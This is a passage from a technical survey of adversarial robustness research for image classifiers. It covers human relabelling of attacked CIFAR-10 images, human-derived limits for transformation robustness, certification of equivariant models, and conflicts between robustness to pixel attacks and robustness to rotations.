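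On average, people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If they also labelled correctly all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This suggests a practical limit of about 90% on the benchmark, so the current top score of 75.28% is about 15 points below human performance and 25 below a perfect score. Separately, Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their training runs that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited training data, though the extrapolation goes far beyond any model they trained.

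The 90% figure is a rough estimate. The three people all belonged to the research team, and nobody tested them on the other 7,371 images. Their accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so they must also have mislabelled at least a tenth of the originals. Some of the shortfall thus comes from hard photographs rather than the attack. But the attack targeted a network, and changes designed to mislead people could lower human accuracy further. The study gives good evidence that some 8/255 balls on CIFAR-10 contain images with a different label, but the exact number is uncertain.

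*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* adds an informal example. At a lecture, its author, Stanislav Fort, showed two pictures attacked within 8/255 and asked the audience to choose the class of each from a short list. Most people agreed with the model, seeing a road in the picture that originally showed a house and a mountain in the one that originally showed the sea. This is weak evidence of how often such attacks change what people see, because the audience saw only two pictures and had few options to choose from.

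Perturbations can also change the category people see in larger photographs, though so far the evidence is for larger budgets. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people saw altered ImageNet photographs for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, changes computed from an adversarially trained network altered the category people chose about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Changes of the same size computed from an ordinary network had little effect. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

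This result counters the objection that only digits are vulnerable. But a budget of 30 is at least ten times the usual ℓ2 budget for ImageNet, so the result doesn't show that perturbations within the usual budget can turn one object into another. It does help explain why the problem became visible as defences improved, because attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that are also meaningful to people.

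Robust networks only partly agree with people about how to classify images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on the images made for its pairs. The average had to be 50%, because each person's answer matched exactly one classifier in the pair. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

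### What researchers have done about such images

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. Removing the 727 raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. However, the list comes from attacks on one model. An attack on another model changes the pictures differently and may make other images invalid, so a fair comparison would need new human labels for each model. They also call for attacks that keep the original object recognizable, which would avoid the relabelling but require a way to measure recognizability.

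Adversarial training can create the same problem. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the weaker attack used during training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and the network then learned to classify the image as a horse. They suggest filtering such images out of training as well.

Another approach is to train on invariance examples with corrected labels. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) asked ten people to label 500 images made with the automated method of Tramèr and colleagues. They then tested networks on the hand-altered digits from the Tramèr study.

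| Training | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people on hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, with relabelled images included | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Including the relabelled images recovered more than half of the lost agreement but lowered accuracy under PGD by about ten points. The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues instead used the labels the program had assigned, further training reduced the standard network's accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

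Before using an attack to judge models, researchers can also test whether people still recognize the altered images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this for an attack that covers photographs with a semi-transparent geometric pattern. People sorted the images into ten distinct categories with no time limit, seeing 25 images at each of four attack strengths. They were more than 93% accurate at every strength. Most of the models tested did much worse, often even at the mildest strength. The human results make it unlikely that the attack caused these errors by changing the correct label.

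## Transformations that change the correct answer

Tests of transformation-specific robustness usually count any change of answer as an error, which is a mistake when the transformation also changes the correct answer. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a 20° rotation but becomes a 9 after 180°, so its label stays correct only within a limited range of angles. A flight path predicted from drone footage should rotate by the same angle as the image. If the question is whether a picture is rotated, rotating it changes the correct answer from no to yes.

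For the digit 6, an evaluator can find the range of angles that leaves the correct answer unchanged and test only inside it. For the flight path, the evaluator knows how the correct answer should change and can check that the model's answer changes the same way. A model that answers questions about rotation always has to detect the rotation.

### Setting the range from human performance

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a vision system should tolerate every change that doesn't affect human recognition. The paper works this out for car recognition, using eight changes, including frost, blur, noise and brightness.

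A limit on the transformation's setting would be crude, because the same setting affects images differently. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening an already bright one can hide it. Hu and colleagues instead limit the visual change, Δv, which they calculate from a standard image-quality score called VIF. This score estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. A perfect copy scores 1, and an altered image that looks better than the original scores above 1. The visual change is

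Δv = 1 − VIF,

or 0 if the alteration improves the image or is too faint for people to see.

Their first requirement, correctness-preservation, is that the model must be at least as accurate on altered images with Δv up to a limit t_c as on the originals. The second, prediction-preservation, concerns the share of altered images on which the model repeats its original prediction. Over all changes up to a limit t_p, this share must be at least as high as it is for barely altered images. Checking this requirement requires no true labels, so it can be done on unlabelled test images.

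In a small example from the paper, a ResNet-50 met the first requirement but failed the second. It met the first because its accuracy was one third both on the original photographs (one of three correct) and on the brightness-altered copies (two of six). It failed the second because it repeated all three of its original predictions on the most mildly altered copies, but repeated its original prediction on only five of the six brightness-altered copies, replacing one wrong label with another on the sixth.

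To find the limits, Hu and colleagues collected answers from about 2,000 people online. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose "car" or "not car". Five people labelled each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each type of change, the researchers sorted 1,000 pairs of original and altered images by Δv and looked for the value where human performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. The table gives some of the limits for ImageNet photographs.

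| Change | Limit for correctness, t_c | Limit for predictions, t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People can evidently still recognize a car after an image has lost most of its visual information. But the limits apply only to similar images. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, both limits for frost were 0.61.

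None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. They came close on ImageNet photographs, where the ResNet-50, for example, recognized 99.5% of the originals and 99.1% of the noisy copies. Some CIFAR-10 models did much worse, and one fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes. Checking predictions as well as accuracy was also useful, because under JPEG compression one of seven CIFAR-10 models had the second-smallest loss of accuracy but changed its predictions the most.

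The test is stricter on models than on people. The range ends only where the decline in people's performance becomes statistically significant, so it can include small declines. But an evaluator has to show with 95% confidence that a model has no decline at all, and a model that did exactly as well on altered images as on originals would usually fail. The requirements are too lenient in one respect, because they compare each model only with itself. A classifier that labels every image "car" satisfies both definitions, so the evaluator also has to check ordinary accuracy.

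This study gives no safe angle for a tilted 6, because VIF suits changes that locally weaken an image or add noise to it, and a rotation moves the content. An evaluator could repeat the experiment with the angle in place of Δv, but the limit would mean something different. Too much frost makes a picture unreadable, whereas a 6 that turns far enough becomes a readable 9, and the model should then answer "9".

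### Checking that a model still responds

If a test counts only unwanted changes of answer, a model can score well by ignoring a transformation even when the answer should change. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, measured both unwanted changes and failures to change on a problem where they could prove every correct answer. The input is a network of points joined by edges, each with a numerical weight, and the model has to find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that connects all the points with the lowest total weight.

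Suppose points A and B are joined by an edge of weight 5, which must be in the minimum spanning tree because nothing else connects them. Suppose two new points, C and D, are joined by an edge of weight 3, and an edge of weight 1 connects A to C. The edge between A and B must stay in the tree, since it is still the only way to reach B. Adding an edge of weight 2 between B and D turns the four edges into a loop. Any three of them connect all four points, so the minimum spanning tree leaves out the heaviest, which is the edge between A and B. In general, attaching new points and edges through a single edge never changes whether an old edge belongs in the tree, but attaching them through two edges can.

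Dong and Qin trained a neural network on graphs of 16 points and tested it on graphs of 64 points. Attaching another 64 points through one edge should not change any answers, but it changed at least one on 53–66% of the graphs that the network had solved perfectly. They then trained the network in three different ways to ignore single-edge attachments. On 16-point graphs, this cut the share of attachments that wrongly changed an answer from 2.9% to between 0.5% and 2.0%, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy.

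The training also made the network miss more changes to the correct answer. When a two-edge attachment altered the tree, the network changed its answer for the affected edge 97.6% of the time before the training, but only 66–79% of the time afterwards. Another test, which altered the tree by lowering the weight of an existing edge, did not detect this loss, because the network's response rate stayed near 99.5%. The network had become less sensitive to attachments in general, so only a test with attachments could reveal the problem. By the same reasoning, someone who trains a digit reader to ignore small rotations should test it on rotations that turn a 6 into a 9, not just on added pen strokes.

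The loss can be avoided in this task. When Dong and Qin ran the original network separately on each block of the graph (a piece that stays connected if any one point is removed), the unwanted changes disappeared and the network responded to real ones as well as before. This requires knowing how to divide the problem, which is easy for spanning trees but not for photographs.

### Questions about the transformation itself

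A photo editor might ask a model whether a picture is blurred or upside down. Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025), in *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, tested whether CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, can recognize such alterations. They applied rotations, flips, blur, colour changes and other alterations to captioned photographs, and added a description of the alteration to each caption. Both models score how well an image matches a text, and the researchers compared these scores in three tests.

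In one test, the model had to match the extended caption to the altered photograph rather than the original. Three versions of CLIP did so 41–43% of the time and two versions of SigLIP 46–47%, compared with 50% for guessing. These below-chance scores suggest that the models tend to match the caption to the original, perhaps because the original fits the rest of the caption better.

In another test, the model saw only the altered photograph and had to prefer the extended caption to the ordinary one. CLIP did so at least 98% of the time, and the two SigLIP versions did so 64% and 47% of the time. But CLIP's scores for the two captions differed only slightly. The test included no unaltered photographs, so CLIP may prefer the longer caption whether or not it is true.

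In the most direct test, the models had to choose the right alteration from 27 descriptions. They were right 2.8–3.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for random guessing. The correct description was among their top five choices 15–18% of the time, again no better than chance.

Anis and colleagues suggest that by becoming invariant to an alteration, these models lose explicit knowledge of it, but the tests don't establish this. CLIP-type models are far from invariant, as OpenCLIP's sensitivity to one-pixel shifts shows. A simpler explanation is that captions on the web rarely mention that a photograph is rotated or has extra contrast, so a model may encode the change without connecting it to the words. Both models are also fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

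A model that predicts a transformation can still be robust to other changes. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) certifies the stability of models that predict the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. Turning the digit another 10° adds 10° to the correct answer, so the prediction has to follow the rotation, but a slight disturbance to the input should hardly change it. By using the gradient of the smoothed model, Zhang and Frank obtained significantly tighter guarantees than the previous best method.

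### A distance that ignores the transformation

Schuchardt and colleagues define robustness for tasks where a group of transformations changes the correct answer by a known rule. For example, suppose the input is the two points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the task is to give the arrow from the second point to the first, which is (2, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the points to (0, 1) and (0, −1). If a measurement error then pushes the first point outwards by 0.1, to (0, 1.1), the correct arrow becomes (0, 2.1).

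The ordinary ℓ2 distance between the original pair and this altered pair is √4.21, or about 2.05, although only the error of 0.1 altered the shape. A ball big enough to contain the altered pair would also contain a pair with both points at the centre, at a distance of 1.41, which has no arrow at all. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore look for a new distance d̂, based on the ordinary distance d, that meets three demands:

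1. Transforming the altered input doesn't change the distance, so d̂(x, g·x′) = d̂(x, x′) for every g in the group.
2. Inputs that were close remain close, so d̂(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x′). This keeps sensor noise and other small errors inside the ball.
3. The new distance is the largest that meets the first two demands. Otherwise a distance that was always zero would qualify.

Only one distance meets all three. By the first demand, d̂(x, x′) equals d̂(x, g·x′) for every g, and by the second, this is at most d(x, g·x′). So d̂(x, x′) can't be larger than the smallest of these values. The smallest value itself also satisfies both demands. Transforming x′ beforehand leaves the same collection of transformed copies to choose from, and one of those copies is x′ itself. The third demand therefore gives

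d̂(x, x′) = min d(x, g·x′), over all g in the group.

They call this the action-induced distance, which is the distance that remains after the best transformation in the group has aligned the two inputs. In the example, turning the altered pair back by 90° gives (1.1, 0) and (−1, 0), which leaves a distance of 0.1. If the group also included shifts, moving the pair 0.05 to the left would reduce the distance to about 0.07.

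Rotations preserve Euclidean distance, so moving a point by 0.1 in any direction and then rotating it can reach the same set of points as rotating it first. The perturbation set therefore consists of every point reached by slightly perturbing x and then applying a transformation from the group.

### Transforming the output back

The outputs need to be treated differently. Let g be the transformation applied to the input, here a quarter turn, and let g⁻¹ be the transformation that undoes it. The table lists three possible answers for the altered pair, with the distance of each from the original answer, (2, 0), measured in three ways.

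| Model's answer | Direct comparison | After the best possible rotation | After turning back by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.1), correct | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (2, 0), unchanged | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| (0, −2.1), backwards | 2.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Comparing the outputs directly favours the model that ignored the rotation. Aligning them with whatever rotation fits best, as the action-induced distance does for inputs, can't distinguish the correct arrow from one that points backwards. Of these methods, only turning the answer back by the exact angle applied to the input gives the correct arrow the lowest score. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) uses the same step to align a model's scores for transformed inputs.

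By Schuchardt and colleagues' definition, then, a prediction f(x) is robust if

max d_out(f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′)) ≤ δ, over all g in the group and all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

If the group contains only the transformation that does nothing, the definition is ordinary robustness within a distance ball. If ε is zero, δ limits the equivariance error, the amount by which the output fails to transform with the input. The group describes the task's symmetry, so the definition also applies to models that lack it.

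### Why an equivariant model needs only an ordinary proof

The new perturbation set is much larger than a distance ball, but a model with the same symmetry as the task needs no new kind of proof. If f is equivariant, then f(g·x′) = g·f(x′), and so

g⁻¹·f(g·x′) = g⁻¹·g·f(x′) = f(x′).

For an equivariant model, the transformation drops out of the definition, leaving d_out(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ for every x′ in the ball. The model is therefore robust in the new sense exactly when it is robust in the ordinary sense.

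In the example, a model that subtracts the second point from the first is equivariant under rotation. If the two points together move a distance of at most 0.1, the arrow changes by at most about 0.14, which happens when each point moves about 0.07 in opposite directions. Because the model is equivariant, this calculation proves that it is robust for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.15 at every angle, even though the calculation involves no rotations.

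The shortcut also avoids computing the action-induced distance, which can be very hard. For graphs, this distance is the number of edges one must add or remove to turn one graph into the other, after matching their points in the best way. Deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

If a model isn't equivariant to a finite group of transformations, averaging can make it so. For rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, one can run the model on all four rotated copies of the input, rotate each output back, and average the results. The averaged model is exactly equivariant but takes four times as much compute to run.

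The ordinary half of the proof still has to succeed, and symmetry doesn't guarantee that. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026) compared ten networks that classify point clouds, which are objects stored as lists of points in space. Three have rotation invariance built in. Larger rotations barely affected their internal descriptions of an object, but on four of five datasets these three were among the networks that random noise disturbed most.

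### Smoothing that keeps the symmetry

Few equivariant networks have a specialized method for proving robustness, and when Schuchardt and colleagues wrote, none existed for networks with continuous symmetries such as rotation. Randomized smoothing works with any network, but it can destroy the symmetry that the shortcut relies on. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the smoothed model stays equivariant if the original network is equivariant, the noise transforms with the input, and transforming the outputs transforms their combined result in the same way.

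Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction meets the condition on noise because rotating it doesn't change its distribution. Noise that only moves points sideways fails the condition. After a quarter turn of the input, it should move points up and down, but it still moves them sideways.

Taking the median of each output coordinate separately can fail because rotating the outputs before taking the median can give a different answer from rotating the median itself. Suppose three noisy copies of the input give the arrows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The median of both coordinates is 0, so the combined answer is (0, 0), which stays the same under any rotation. But rotating all three arrows by 45° first gives (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), and their median is (0, 0.71).

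Center smoothing avoids this by returning the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. In practice, it picks the sampled output whose median distance to the others is smallest. Rotation doesn't change the distances between outputs, so the method picks the same sample after every rotation.

Averaging the outputs also keeps the symmetry, but certifying the average requires known limits on how large the outputs can be. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies this averaging to predicted paths. The averaged path rotates with the scene only if the original model's path does.

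### Results for point clouds, molecules and graphs

Schuchardt and colleagues first certified classifiers of three-dimensional objects from ModelNet40, each stored as a list of 1,024 points. The order of the points does not affect the object, so the group contains every reordering. Swapping the two points in the earlier example gives an ordinary distance of 2.8 but an action-induced distance of zero.

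With noise of σ = 0.2, two standard networks, PointNet and DGCNN, stayed above 80% accuracy, and DGCNN had clearly more certified predictions. With σ between 0.05 and 0.25, the certificates reached distances of up to about 0.8. A distance of 0.8 spread evenly over all points moves each one by 0.025 in an object of radius 1. More noise increases the certified distance but lowers accuracy, which for DGCNN fell from 90.4% at σ = 0.05 to 79.9% at σ = 0.25.

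This experiment shows that older proofs cover more than their designers may have thought, but it doesn't show robustness to rotation, because neither network was rotation invariant. 3DVerifier, which was made for PointNet, proves robustness to ordinary ℓ2 changes of 0.959 on average. PointNet ignores the order of the points, so the same proofs also hold after any reordering. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports higher robustness than randomized smoothing at every distance tested. Its guarantees would also hold after any reordering if the whole procedure ignores the order of the points.

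The molecular experiment did include rotation. The task is to predict the force on each atom, and when a molecule turns, the forces turn with it. Schuchardt and colleagues used DimeNet++, an equivariant network, with center smoothing on eight molecules. They certified upper bounds on how much the predicted forces could change if the atoms moved by up to 2 femtometres in total, combined with any rotation, shift or reordering. The average bounds were between 2 and 13 times smaller than the network's average prediction errors.

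This demonstrates the method well, but the disturbances are extremely small. Two femtometres is about the radius of a small atomic nucleus, and a chemical bond is about 50,000 times longer. Both the certified distance and the bound on the forces grew roughly in proportion to the noise, so a hundred times as much noise would make the force bounds several times larger than the prediction errors. The bounds also varied greatly between networks. SphereNet's were more than ten times worse than SchNet's, although SphereNet predicted forces more accurately.

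The aim was to cover errors from measurement and from earlier steps of a simulation, rather than attacks. For larger disturbances, a search for failures may be more practical. *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* (Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues, 2025) searches for arrangements of atoms on which a model's error reaches a chosen size, then adds them to the model's training data. The resulting models gave stable results for liquid water after training on hundreds of structures, where earlier work typically needed thousands. Training on these arrangements improves the model but does not guarantee its accuracy on arrangements that the search missed.

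For graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues extended existing proofs to let the user set separate weights for adding and removing edges or attributes. In a test on Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, raising the weight of adding an attribute from 1 to 4 increased certified accuracy from 6.6% to 23.4% when the total weight of changes was limited to 25. An increase is unsurprising, since the limit then allows six additions instead of 25. But raising the weight of removals had no noticeable effect, so additions seem to account for most of the loss in certified accuracy.

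### Where the definition stops working

Using the definition requires knowing the symmetry of the task. If the assumed symmetry is wrong, a proof will establish the wrong property, even if the proof is valid. For example, rotating an isolated molecule rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way, but this isn't true if a fixed electric field also acts on the atoms.

Scaling causes a different problem because it changes distances. Doubling the size of the two-point example turns an error of 0.1 into one of 0.2, so it matters whether the error comes before or after scaling. Schuchardt and colleagues describe a version of the definition that also transforms the original input, but it requires robustness for every transformed version of that input at once, which is a stronger claim.

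On images, the definition applies exactly to quarter turns. At other angles, interpolation breaks exact equivariance, and so do the corner artefacts that *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) describes. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) proves an upper bound on the equivariance error of one kind of network. The bound depends largely on pixel spacing, and the proof assumes that the underlying image varies smoothly, which describes sharp edges poorly.

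*Residual Rotation Correction using Tactile Equivariance* (2025) describes a robot system with a similar difficulty. The system uses touch to work out how far an object has turned on the robot's finger. Its equivariant network could in theory handle angles absent from its training data, but it represents only a limited set of rotations exactly, so training also includes randomly rotated examples to cover the others.

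Schuchardt and colleagues left proofs for such almost equivariant models to future work, but part of their result still holds. Suppose the model's output is always within η of the output of some exactly equivariant model, and that rotation doesn't change distances between outputs. Then g⁻¹·f(g·x′) is within 2η of f(x′), so an ordinary guarantee of δ becomes one of δ + 2η for every transformation. With δ = 0.14 and η = 0.02, the new limit is 0.18.

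*Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves a limit that could serve as η. This limit shrinks to zero as the non-equivariant parts of the network shrink to zero, but it can grow very quickly with the number of layers, so it may be too loose for deep networks. Measured errors can't replace it because they are usually averages over test images, while the guarantee requires a limit that holds for every input and transformation.

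Such guarantees are useful in practice because exact symmetry isn't always best. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) tested approximately equivariant models on predicting how pedestrians move. In most of the five scenes, these models made smaller errors than both an ordinary transformer and a fully equivariant one.

Digits are a harder case because some rotations change their labels. If a 10° turn never changed the correct label of any image, eighteen such turns wouldn't either, and an upside-down 6 would still be a 6. An evaluator can restrict the definition to turns of at most 30°, which is sensible for most digits, but then can't use equivariance to prove robustness for all images at once. A model that gave every possible image the same label before and after a 10° turn would, by the same eighteen steps, give a 6 and a 9 the same label. Any model that can read both digits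 must change its answer in at least one of those steps, so its robustness to small rotations has to be proved separately for each image.

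## Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

Training a network against pixel attacks doesn't reliably make it more robust to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search of 775 rotations and shifts on networks with ℓ∞ adversarial training. The accuracy of these networks was 1.2% on MNIST, compared with 26.0% for standard training, and 6.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.8% for standard training.

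On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network's extra weakness came from shifts. Under the worst shift alone, it had 34% accuracy and the standard network had 90%, but under the worst rotation alone the two were about level, at 72% and 71%. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network did slightly worse than the standard one under shifts alone (59% against 66%) and rotations alone (21% against 25%). But it also started lower, at 80% on unaltered images against 93%, so the two networks kept almost the same share of their starting accuracy.

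Later studies made the same comparison with their own networks. Tramèr and Boneh also searched rotations and shifts exhaustively in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), while Rowe and colleagues used a grid of 300 points. The table gives accuracy under the worst rotation and shift.

| Study | MNIST, standard | MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained |
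|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| Rowe and colleagues | 0.2% | 0.6% | 25.9% | 18.5% |

In the two later studies, the standard MNIST network already had almost zero accuracy, so the drop from 26% to 1% depends on the particular networks. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training helped slightly in two studies and hurt in one. None of the ℓ∞-trained networks reached 20% accuracy.

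The evidence is clearer in the opposite direction, where training only on transformations did not bring robustness to pixel attacks. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0.0% under pixel attacks on both datasets, and those of Rowe and colleagues did no better.

Engstrom and colleagues also combined the attacks by running PGD on images that they had already rotated and shifted. The drops in accuracy roughly added up. If pixel changes alone lowered a network's accuracy by 20 points and rotations alone lowered it by 30, the two together would lower it by about 50.

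### A task in which the two conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in one simple task, no classifier can do well against both attacks. Each input belongs to a class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consists of numbers laid out on a grid like pixels:

- One strong feature, x₀, has mean y and standard deviation 1/α.
- Each of d weak features has mean yα/√d and standard deviation 1.

With α = 2 and d = 784, x₀ averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign gives the correct class 97.7% of the time. A weak feature averages only 0.07 in the direction of the class and is almost useless alone. But the sign of the sum of the weak features is also correct 97.7% of the time, so a classifier can rely on either x₀ or the weak features.

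The pixel attack can change every number by up to 0.14, twice the weak features' mean. This is enough to shift the weak features' averages to those of the opposite class, but it barely affects x₀. A classifier that uses only x₀ is still right about 96% of the time.

The rotation attack can move x₀ but can't change its value. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them has no effect. The proof can therefore treat a small rotation or shift as a swap between x₀ and some other position. Shifts of up to 3 pixels each way allow 7 × 7 = 49 positions, counting the original one.

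A classifier that always reads the original position will now often find a weak feature there. Searching for x₀ doesn't work well either. For an input of class +1, about a dozen of the other 48 values will lie between 0.5 and 1.5 by chance, and x₀ usually lies in the same range. The classifier could ignore all 49 positions and add up the rest. That gives the right answer about 97% of the time, but the pixel attack then defeats it.

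No better rule avoids this, because the two attacks can produce nearly identical inputs from opposite classes. On an input of class −1, the pixel attack leaves x₀ near −1 and makes the weak features lean positive. On an input of class +1, the weak features already lean positive, and the rotation attack hides x₀ among the other positions and replaces it with a value that looks like a strong feature of class −1. A classifier can hardly tell these two inputs apart, so it tends to give both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

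If the rotation attack can move x₀ to N positions, the average of a classifier's error rates under the two attacks is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N).

The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so with many positions no classifier does much better than guessing. For N = 49, α = 2 and d of at least 200, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that the average error is at least about 42.5%. A separate classifier for each attack can keep its error against that attack below 10%.

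Real images violate several of the proof's assumptions. The evidence for an image's label isn't concentrated in one pixel, neighbouring pixels are related, and rotation blends pixel values through interpolation as well as moving them. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that distributions like the one in the proof are much simpler than real data.

The proof also assumes that altered inputs keep their original labels even when inputs from opposite classes become almost identical, so that no observer could label both correctly. Most photographs don't become this ambiguous at the usual settings. People can generally recognize a dog after a small rotation or a faint pixel change, so in principle some classifier can be robust to both. The theorem gives a plausible reason why networks struggle: features that resist one attack may fail under the other. But it doesn't show that this trade-off is unavoidable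 for photographs.

Rowe and colleagues prove a related result for an attacker who moves the strong feature and then applies the full pixel budget. A linear classifier gives each pixel a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the feature can move to an eighth of all positions, no linear classifier gets more than half of the inputs right.

The restriction to linear classifiers matters. Suppose the task is to tell a black 28 × 28 image from one with a single white pixel at the centre. A classifier that checks whether the centre pixel is brighter than 0.5 tolerates any ℓ∞ change below 0.5, but fails if the white pixel moves. A linear classifier that is invariant to cyclic shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it can only use total brightness, and changing each pixel by 0.0007 is enough to fool it. A nonlinear classifier can avoid this conflict. If it checks whether any pixel is brighter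 than 0.5, it handles every shift and still tolerates any ℓ∞ change below 0.5.

### Training against both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against both attacks by generating a pixel change and a rotation with a shift for each training image, then training on whichever caused the higher loss. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives the share of test images that each network labelled correctly under both attacks when each was applied separately.

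| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attacks only | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The more damaging of the two | 83.8% | 65.7% |

Joint training helped a great deal, but the joint networks fell short of the best possible scores by 7.6 points on MNIST and 5.3 points on CIFAR-10. One network would reach those scores, 91.4% and 71.0%, if it matched each specialist against its own attack. The CIFAR-10 budget was also only half the usual one.

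Robustness under one pixel norm can also conflict with robustness under another, and more severely than ℓ∞ robustness conflicts with robustness to rotation. When Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, it resisted all three on only 52.4% of images. Of the three networks trained against a single attack type, even the weakest scored 71.8% against its own attack. The jointly trained network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This works well against ℓ∞ attacks, but against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks it only masks the gradient, so attacks that used no gradients broke it.

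Rowe and colleagues found a smaller loss of robustness from joint training on CIFAR-10. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs for an original image and its altered version. Their jointly trained network scored 50.7% under a strong pixel attack, compared with 53.0% for a network trained only for pixel robustness. Under rotations and shifts, it scored 77.4%, compared with 82.0% for a network trained only for spatial robustness. Its accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same as that of the pixel-trained network.

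Resisting each attack separately doesn't protect a network against their combination. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who splits one budget between rotations and pixel changes, for example by using half the range of rotations and half of ε. This lowered the accuracy of networks trained against both attacks from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Splitting a budget between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

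Rowe and colleagues object that splitting the budget makes this attacker unreasonably weak. When they applied both changes at full strength, their joint network's accuracy fell from 49.9% to 14.3%. Even 14.3% may overstate its robustness, because the attack first picks the rotation and shift that do the most damage alone and only then adds pixel changes. It can therefore miss a milder rotation that would do more damage when combined with pixel changes.

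### Larger rotations and larger pixel budgets

In *You can't have it all*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) also looked for a conflict, by strengthening one kind of training in steps and tracking how the other kind of robustness changed. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they measured how often a prediction stayed the same under a random rotation or shift, and how often it did under a PGD attack.

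Training on wider ranges of rotations or shifts made networks more stable under those transformations and less stable under pixel attacks. A pixel attack at 2/255 changed more than half of the predictions of a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 with rotations through the full circle. The same attack changed fewer predictions when the network was trained on rotations of up to 60°, but that network was less stable under large rotations. The same pattern appeared with shifts and in networks built to be equivariant to rotation.

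Kamath and colleagues trained networks against pixel attacks, with perturbation limits of up to 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on the colour datasets. As the limit rose, the networks' predictions changed more often under random rotations and shifts.

The pattern is convincing because it holds across datasets. The loss of stability in adversarially trained networks matters more in practice than the loss of robustness from wider rotations, because it appeared under random transformations that an ordinary camera might produce. Networks without adversarial training have almost no robustness at 8/255, so wider rotations could only reduce their resistance to much smaller changes. These experiments don't measure the worst rotation for each image, which may be why their results are more regular than the mixed results of the grid searches.

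Kamath and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation for the effect of wider rotations. As networks became more stable under spatial transformations, the average distance from an image to the decision boundary shrank, so a smaller pixel change could move an image across it.

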